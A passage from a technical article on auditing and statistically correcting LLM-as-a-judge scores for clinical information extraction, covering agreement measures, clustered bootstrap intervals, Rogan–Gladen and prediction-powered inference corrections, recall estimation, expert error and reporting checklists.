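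Verbal labels such as "substantial" are another problem. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the usual labels for kappa do not apply to AC1. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one set of ratings had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial"). Based on the published agreement rate, the AC1 of 0.80 for the uncoded extractions corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.68. AC1 is still a reasonable choice for skewed data, but a reader needs the four counts to see which way the judge errs.

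### How many items are enough?

The precision of the audit depends mainly on how often the judge and the expert disagree. Write d for the share of items on which they disagree, (b + c)/n, and g for the difference in precision, (b − c)/n. For independent items, the 95% interval extends about

1.96 × √((d − g²) / n)

on either side of g.

Suppose a pilot study suggests that the judge and the expert will disagree on 12% of items and that precision will be 2.5 points higher with the judge. An audit of 100 items would have a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.1194/100), or 6.8 points. The interval would run from about −4 to +9 points, so the audit could not establish whether the judge was too lenient or too strict. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 1,150 items, or about 380 if the judge and the expert disagreed on only 4% of items. At 12% disagreement, the audit would need about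 1,500 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.5 points.

This formula is unreliable when there are few disagreements. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* cites simulations in which other methods, such as Tango's interval, worked better for paired comparisons.

The formula also assumes that items are independent. Several items usually come from the same note, and a judge that misreads a list copied from an old visit may get every item on it wrong. If an audit covers 100 items, four from each of 25 notes, and the judge and the expert always agree or disagree about a whole note, the audit has only 25 independent observations. The margin doubles to 13.5 points, and reducing it to 2 points requires about 1,150 notes instead of 1,150 items. Most real data fall between full independence and this extreme.

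The usual solution is to resample whole documents:

1. From the audited documents, draw the same number at random, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all the items from each document drawn, and recalculate both scores and their difference.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

The method also works for recall and F1, where (b − c)/n does not apply. If the audit oversampled some groups, the resampling must be done within each group and keep the weights. Fox and colleagues resampled by consultation because test notes from the same consultation shared a transcript and a list of facts. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, includes this type of resampling, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for paired and clustered data.

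Ignoring such problems can make the margin of error much too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research which found that the standard errors in typical LLM evaluations are 40–60% too small. If so, a reported margin of 7 points should be about 12 to 18.

### Checks that need no expert labels

Some checks cost much less than an audit. They can suggest the direction of an error, but they rarely measure its size.

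Evaluators can insert known facts into a text to test the system, or introduce errors into the system's output to test the judge. If the judge accepts 30 of 100 altered drug doses, measured precision is probably too high, unless the judge also rejects many correct items. Evaluators can check for that by giving the judge items they know to be correct, such as facts they inserted themselves.

The result also depends on how the scorer counts the planted items. In the test by Seitl and colleagues, the system found 18% of the invented "insights" when the names had to match exactly and 75% when a language model decided the matches. For each type of item, they reported the score from whichever rule gave the highest one, which can only raise the estimate.

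Planting an omission is harder, because clinical notes often repeat the same fact. Fox and colleagues made 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a note, and 55 failed their checks. In most of these failures, the fact was still present in some form or the note no longer read naturally. Without such checks, an evaluator might blame a judge for overlooking an omission that did not exist.

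If a second judge from another model family gives the same items a different score, at least one of the two scores is wrong by half the difference or more. In Gun's audit, the quotation supported the extracted event in 89.6% of one group of records according to Claude Opus 5.5, but in 76.2% according to GPT-6.2 Sol. At least one of these figures was therefore off by 6.7 points or more, but the comparison cannot show which. Running the same judge twice is much less informative. Opus's overall verdicts matched between runs 95–97% of the time and matched GPT's 86% of the time.

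Two judges can also agree because they share a weakness. When Fox and colleagues replaced their GPT judge with a Gemini model, the new judge also did far better on added or altered facts (0.95–0.96, where 0.5 is chance) than on omissions (0.55–0.68). Agreement between two judges is therefore weak evidence about recall.

Evaluators can test whether earlier labels or scores are biasing the judge by running it again without them. Duricic (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, attached wrong labels to items from a human-labelled industry dataset. The wrong labels prevented 48% of the corrections that judges would otherwise have made and changed 10% of correct verdicts to the wrong label. A warning to ignore the labels reduced the harm to accuracy but did not remove the overall effect. A judge that verifies extracted items has to see them, so the equivalent test is to have it list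 the items in the text first and then compare them with the output.

Mahbub and colleagues used later specialist care to check the extractions. For veterans with no alcohol code, the extracted text predicted this care with an AUC of 0.67, close to the 0.70 for patients whose codes and notes agreed. This does not test the judge. To do that, evaluators could compare patients whose extractions the judge accepted with patients whose extractions it rejected. If both groups later received treatment equally often, the judge might be rejecting real diagnoses or accepting false ones, or treatment might depend mostly on other things, such as access to care. Experts would therefore still have to read some of the notes.

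### Warning signs

The signs in this table are reasons to look more closely. None of them proves that a score is wrong.

| Warning sign | Likely error | Check that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts almost every item | Precision too high | Alter some items and count how many the judge still accepts |
| Recall is close to 1, or nearly equal to precision in every category | Recall too high, because the reference came from the output | Have experts list all items in a random sample that includes empty texts |
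| The system and the judge use the same excerpts or instructions | Precision and recall too high | Have experts read whole texts, including some on which the system and the judge agree |
| The score drops when the judge no longer sees earlier labels or the output | Score with labels or output visible too high | Compare both sets of verdicts with blind expert labels |
| Rejections are concentrated in one category | Precision too low in that category | Have experts review accepted and rejected items from it without seeing the verdicts |
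| The judge's reasons mention missing detail or unusual wording | Precision too low | Have experts decide whether the rubric requires the detail |
| The judge's list is much longer than an expert's | Recall too low | Have experts mark which of the extra items the task asks for |
| The judge saw only part of the text | Precision too low | Run the judge again on the whole text |
| Patients with rejected diagnoses have the same outcomes as patients with accepted ones | Precision too low | Have experts read a random sample of both groups' notes |

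The same evaluation can show signs that one score is too high and another too low. If the judge in the invented audit had accepted only 70 items and listed five omissions, precision would have been too low (0.70) and recall too high (0.93), but F1 would still have matched the experts' 0.80.

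## Can a small expert sample correct a judge-based score?

An audit sample can correct a judge-based score as well as test it. If experts label a random sample, the correction removes most of the judge's bias. But the corrected score is often only slightly more precise than a score based on the experts' labels alone, and it can be less precise.

Suppose a system extracts 10,000 items and a judge model accepts 8,500 of them, so precision appears to be 0.85. Experts then check 100 of the items, chosen at random:

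| | Experts accept | Experts reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 76 | 8 | 84 |
| Judge rejects | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judge models. It requires two facts about the judge:

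- Sensitivity is the share of correct items that the judge accepts, here 76/80 or 0.95.
- Specificity is the share of wrong items that the judge rejects, here 12/20 or 0.60.

The earlier formula for apparent precision combines these two rates with the true precision. Solving it for true precision gives

true precision = (acceptance rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, the corrected precision is 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. But the specificity comes from only 20 wrong items. If the judge had rejected 10 of them instead of 12, specificity would be 0.50 and the corrected precision would be 0.35/0.45, or 0.78, which is 4 points lower.

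The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts correct and wrong items equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies every sampling error. Write θ for the corrected precision, p for the acceptance rate among n judged items, q₁ and q₀ for sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of correct and wrong items in the audit. The 95% margin is then approximately

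1.96 × √[ p(1 − p)/n + θ²·q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²·q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ ] / J.

In the example, this is 10 points either way, or 0.72 to 0.92. Having the judge check more items shrinks only the first term, which is already tiny. The 20 wrong items contribute as much uncertainty as the 80 correct ones.

A formula from Choi and colleagues implies that the best mix for 100 labels would be about 36 wrong items and 64 correct ones. But evaluators don't know which items are wrong until the experts check them. They can find more wrong items by oversampling those that the judge rejected, though they then have to weight the sample when they estimate the error rates.

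Lee and colleagues also adjust the interval for small samples, mainly by adding one success and one failure to each error-rate estimate. They simulated 1,000 judged items and 200 human labels, using a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. The adjusted intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never did, except where the judge's false positives and false negatives cancelled out.

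### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the experts' result and uses the judge to adjust for an unrepresentative sample:

corrected score = expert mean + λ × (judge's mean on all items − judge's mean on the audit sample).

The weight λ determines how much the judge's verdicts count. At full weight (λ = 1), the example gives 0.80 + (0.85 − 0.84) = 0.81. The judge accepted 85% of all items but 84% of those in the sample, which suggests that the sample was slightly worse than the collection as a whole.

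A later version, PPI++, chooses λ to minimize the variance of the estimate. Here the best λ is about 0.65, which gives an estimate of 0.807. A simpler calculation gives almost the same result. In the audit, 76 of the 84 items that the judge accepted were correct, as were 4 of the 16 it rejected. Applying these rates to the 8,500 accepted and 1,500 rejected items gives about 8,065 correct items out of 10,000.

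The next table compares the methods on this example.

| Method | Precision | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.85 | ±0.01, ignoring the judge's errors |
| Experts alone | 0.80 | ±0.08 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.82 | ±0.10 |
| PPI at full weight | 0.81 | ±0.07 |
| PPI with the best weight | 0.81 | ±0.06 |

The Rogan–Gladen margin is wider than the margin from the 100 expert labels alone. With the best weight, PPI narrows the margin to about what 156 expert labels would give alone.

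### When does the judge add precision?

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the order in the table holds in general for large random samples and yes-or-no verdicts. PPI at full weight is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and PPI with the best weight is as precise as any standard method can be. In the paper's simulations, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of tuned PPI when the judge was right on only 60% of correct items and 60% of wrong items.

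They also tested the methods on user votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges, and their J was only 0.14 to 0.46. With human labels for 10% of the comparisons, the average 90% interval was 0.76–0.96 wide for Rogan–Gladen, 0.35–0.44 for PPI at full weight and 0.27–0.30 for tuned PPI. The Rogan–Gladen intervals are nearly useless, since a win rate must lie between 0 and 1. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human labels alone would give intervals about 0.24–0.26 wide, narrower than any of the three methods produced. The judges therefore seem to have added no precision, even with tuned PPI.

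Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Free Lunch* that PPI++ beats expert labels alone only if the correlation between judge and expert exceeds a threshold that depends on the number of labels. This is because PPI++ has to estimate how much weight to give the judge from the same few expert labels, which adds error.

Rogan–Gladen needs a more accurate judge. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally accurate on correct and wrong items must be right on at least 85% of each before the correction can improve on expert labels alone, or about 89% if true precision is 0.80. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot votes met the formula's condition, though GPT-4.1 mini did on an easier benchmark. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) likewise found that a test using a noisy judge outperformed direct human testing only when the judge had high sensitivity and few false positives.

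Choi and colleagues calculated how many expert labels a Rogan–Gladen correction would save over checking answers directly when eight models judged each other's answers to multiple-choice questions. It would save labels for only 6 of 56 judge–model pairs on a text benchmark and for none on a benchmark with images. The largest saving was for GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, where direct checking would take 1.45 times as many labels as the correction. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, the correction would take four times as many labels as direct checking, even though most of the verdicts were right. These figures are optimistic because they assume an ideal mix of correct and wrong items.

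Judges can help more on other tasks. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) measured the share of relevant products among the top four search results. Adding verdicts from Claude 3 Sonnet to 30 human annotations reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about the same as using 48 human annotations alone.

### Can one audit serve several systems?

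One advantage of Rogan–Gladen over PPI is that evaluators can reuse the judge's error rates for a system with a different precision. Suppose the same judge accepts 70% of a second system's items, and its sensitivity and specificity stay at 0.95 and 0.60. Rogan–Gladen gives 0.30/0.55 ≈ 0.55, which is correct. PPI at full weight with the first system's audit gives 0.80 + (0.70 − 0.84) = 0.66. Lee and colleagues show that PPI is biased here because it requires the audit sample and the new items to have the same average judge error.

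The advantage disappears if the judge's error rates differ between the two systems. Suppose both systems have a precision of 0.80, but the judge shares more errors with the second and rejects only 40% of its wrong items, compared with 60% for the first. It then accepts 84% of the first system's items and 88% of the second's. Correcting both with the first system's error rates gives 0.80 and 0.87. The correction nearly doubles the false difference of 4 points because it divides the difference by J.

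In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a severe case of this on multiple-choice biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

| Method | Gemma minus Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.048 | – |
| Judge alone | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
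| Rogan–Gladen, shared audit | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate audits | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
| Tuned PPI, separate audits | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |

Sharing the audit made a small advantage for Gemma look like a large and certain disadvantage. Only tuned PPI gave the right direction with an interval that excluded zero, but it overstated the difference, and its interval did not contain the true value.

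Checking whether J differs between systems helps, but the corrected comparison can still be wrong. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no clear difference in J, and the two models were almost equally accurate (+0.003). The shared Rogan–Gladen correction still estimated a difference of −0.089, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler also proves that PPI does not avoid the problem, because it stays unbiased with a shared audit only if λ is 1/J, which makes it the same as Rogan–Gladen. Evaluators comparing two extraction systems therefore need expert labels for both.

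### Recall and F1

Published work on these corrections mostly covers averages of yes-or-no verdicts, such as precision. Little of it covers recall or F1 for extraction, and Fiedler explicitly excludes such nonlinear metrics. The PPI formula does extend to them, provided that experts read whole texts and list what the system missed.

Suppose the 10,000 items came from 10,000 notes and the 100 audited items from 100 randomly chosen notes, which experts read in full. The experts find 20 missed items in those notes, and the judge finds 10. Each audited note represents 100 notes, so the evaluator multiplies the difference between the two counts by 100 and adds the resulting 1,000 items to the judge's total of missed items.

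| | Judge, 100 notes | Experts, 100 notes | Judge, all notes | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted items | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Correct extractions | 84 | 80 | 8,500 | 8,100 |
| Missed items | 10 | 20 | 1,100 | 2,100 |
| Precision | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Recall | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| F1 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

The correction changes recall by 9 points and precision by 4, so correcting precision alone would have left most of the error in F1. The Rogan–Gladen estimator can't correct for missed items in free text because it needs the judge's specificity, which would require a count of all the items the judge correctly left off its list.

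Bootstrapping whole notes can also give a confidence interval for the corrected F1. *A Note on the Prediction-Powered Bootstrap* (2024) describes a version that works for any quantity with a sensible ordinary estimator. The evaluator resamples both the audited notes and the remaining ones.

The bootstrap fails when experts find no missed items in the sample. Every resample then also contains none, so the interval does not account for possible omissions. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) warns that small samples of unretrieved documents can misleadingly suggest perfect recall. If experts find nothing in 100 of 9,000 empty notes, up to about 3% of those notes could still contain a missed item. With 900 correct extractions elsewhere and one missed item per affected note, recall could be between 0.77 and 1.00.

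Older research offers ways to choose which items experts label, so that estimating F1 takes fewer labels. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) describes a form of importance sampling, which samples the most informative items more often and weights the results to compensate. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) found that such sampling generally helped most when positive cases were rare, and *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021) proposes a variant that outperformed the standard version. These methods choose from a fixed list of candidates, so they suit a checklist of diagnoses better than free text, where a missed item may not be on the list.

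For a checklist, medical statistics also offers a direct correction of recall against an imperfect reference:

corrected recall = (F × s − U) / (R − (1 − s) × N),

where N is the number of notes, F the number that the system flags for a diagnosis, R the number that the reference flags, U the number that only the system flags, and s the reference's specificity. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, found in simulations that this method worked well when the errors of the test and the reference were independent, but failed when they were clearly correlated. It could also give values below 0 or above 1 when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of patients had the disease.

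The correction can fail badly when the classifier and the reference make the same mistakes, as Foody's simulated classifier with a true recall of 0.80 shows. Among 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive, the classifier flags 260 and the reference flags 180, and the reference's specificity is 0.90. If their mistakes are independent, the classifier flags 170 cases that the reference doesn't, and the corrected recall is 64/80, or 0.80. If the classifier repeats every mistake in the reference, it flags only 90 cases that the reference doesn't, and the formula gives an impossible recall of 144/80, or 1.80. Since extraction systems and judges often share errors, this correction is risky without lists that experts have made themselves.

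### Silent judges and mixed categories

A judge that accepts every item has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so the Rogan–Gladen formula becomes 0/0. PPI returns the expert mean, as it would without the judge, because the judge's average is the same in the sample and in the full set.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automated quality check for a coffee brand's ordering assistant that passed all 100 conversations in a batch where human reviewers found 23 distinct defects. When a check reports no defects, the Rogan–Gladen estimate of the defect rate is zero or negative, whatever the true rate.

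In a set of 220 conversations that also produced no failures, the judge model's notes described suspected bugs in 125. The automated check ignored those notes and failed a conversation only for technical errors or violations of fixed rules. When a judge rejects nothing, evaluators should therefore read its raw output before concluding that it cannot detect errors.

Rogan–Gladen also gives a precision above 1 whenever the judge's acceptance rate is higher than its estimated sensitivity, for example if the judge accepts 97% of all items but only 95% of the correct ones in the audit. Capping the result at 1 hides evidence that an error rate is wrong or too uncertain.

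Average error rates can mislead when the judge's error rate varies by category and the audit has a different mix of categories from the full set. Suppose the judge rejects 80% of wrong diagnoses but only 40% of wrong drugs. If the audit contains equally many of each, the estimated specificity is 0.60. If three-quarters of the wrong items in the full set are drugs, the true specificity is 0.50, and the corrected precision in the first example should be 0.78 instead of 0.82. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives a similar warning about error rates from a convenience sample. A random audit avoids this problem for the overall score.

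Unequal error rates don't cause this problem for PPI as long as the audit is random. However, its usual formulas assume that evaluators fixed the sampling plan in advance. If they add notes from a category because the first results looked odd, they need weights or one of the newer methods for adaptive sampling that *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) discusses.

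### Experts who make mistakes

All these corrections bring the score closer to what the experts would have given, whether or not the experts are right. Suppose true precision is 0.80, and experts accept 95% of correct items and 5% of wrong ones. They would accept 77% of all items on average, so both PPI and Rogan–Gladen would correct the score toward 0.77 rather than 0.80.

Expert errors also make the judge look worse. Of 100 items, these experts would reject 23, including 4 that are correct. A perfect judge would accept those 4, so its measured specificity would be 19/23, or 0.83.

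Choi and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen formula can also correct for the experts' errors. In this example, (0.77 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05) gives 0.80. But this requires measuring the experts' error rates, for instance by having a more reliable panel settle a sample of cases. A larger audit cannot remove the uncertainty in those rates. Recovering the judge's true error rates also requires its errors to be independent of the experts', which is doubtful when both make errors on the same ambiguous notes.

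A particular risk is that experts overlook items the LLM missed. In *Catching One in Five*, two annotators independently labelled 80 conversations and agreed on 72. However, one found defects in 15 conversations, while the other found defects in only 8 of those 15 and in one more. If experts overlook the LLM's omissions at a similar rate, corrected recall will still be too high.

### Corrections with few or no expert labels

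When expert labels are scarce, evaluators can limit the range of the judge's estimated error rates. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the true score and the judge's error rates together from all the data, but keep each error rate within a 75% interval calculated from the human labels. In the running example, specificity would have to lie between roughly 0.47 and 0.71. The best estimate without limits is about 0.58, so the limits would change nothing.

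The limits matter more when there are fewer labels. The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all items alike. A version that also grouped items by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative, making the typical error about 16% smaller. The method introduces some bias when the true error rate lies outside the interval, which will happen about a quarter of the time.

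Several imperfect judges can replace the expert labels under stronger assumptions. Three judges' yes-or-no verdicts on an item can form eight patterns, and the frequencies of these patterns provide seven independent numbers. The share of correct items and each judge's sensitivity and specificity make seven unknowns. Evaluators can solve for all seven if the judges do better than chance and make independent mistakes. Two judges are not enough, because they provide only three numbers for five unknowns.

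The weak point is the assumption that judges make errors independently. Three judges that always made the same mistakes would always agree, and the calculation would score them as perfect. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, relax the assumption by allowing judges to share errors that come from measured features of a text, such as its length or difficulty. They recommend using models from different families and randomly varying the prompts, and they provide a test of the assumption for four or more judges.

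But measured features may not capture enough of the correlation between judges, since *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that difficulty explained little of it. Judges that all receive the same incomplete excerpt will also miss the same items. For extraction, this approach is better suited to testing how much a result depends on the judge than to replacing an audit.

Without labels or independent judges, an evaluator can still report a range for precision. If earlier audits suggest that the judge's sensitivity is between 0.90 and 1.00 and its specificity between 0.50 and 0.70, an acceptance rate of 0.85 is compatible with a precision from 0.70 to 0.92. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) calculates similar ranges for the apparent sensitivity and specificity of a diagnostic model whose test data was labelled by an LLM. It finds the ends of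 each range by assuming that the model and the LLM agree as much or as little as their error rates allow.

### What should a paper report?

Fiedler gives a seven-point checklist for judge-based evaluations. For extraction, a paper should report at least:

- the raw judge-based precision, recall and F1, the corrected scores, and the correction method
- the scores from the expert labels alone, so that readers can see what the judge added
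- the number of texts and items in the audit, and how the evaluators chose them
- the four counts of items that both, only the judge, only the experts or neither accepted, with the resulting sensitivity, specificity and J
- whether experts read whole texts for missed items, including texts from which the system extracted nothing
- whether each system had its own audit and, if not, evidence that the judge's error rates are the same for all of them
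- 95% intervals that include the uncertainty from the audit and treat items from the same text as related
- how often two experts agreed, and how they settled disagreements
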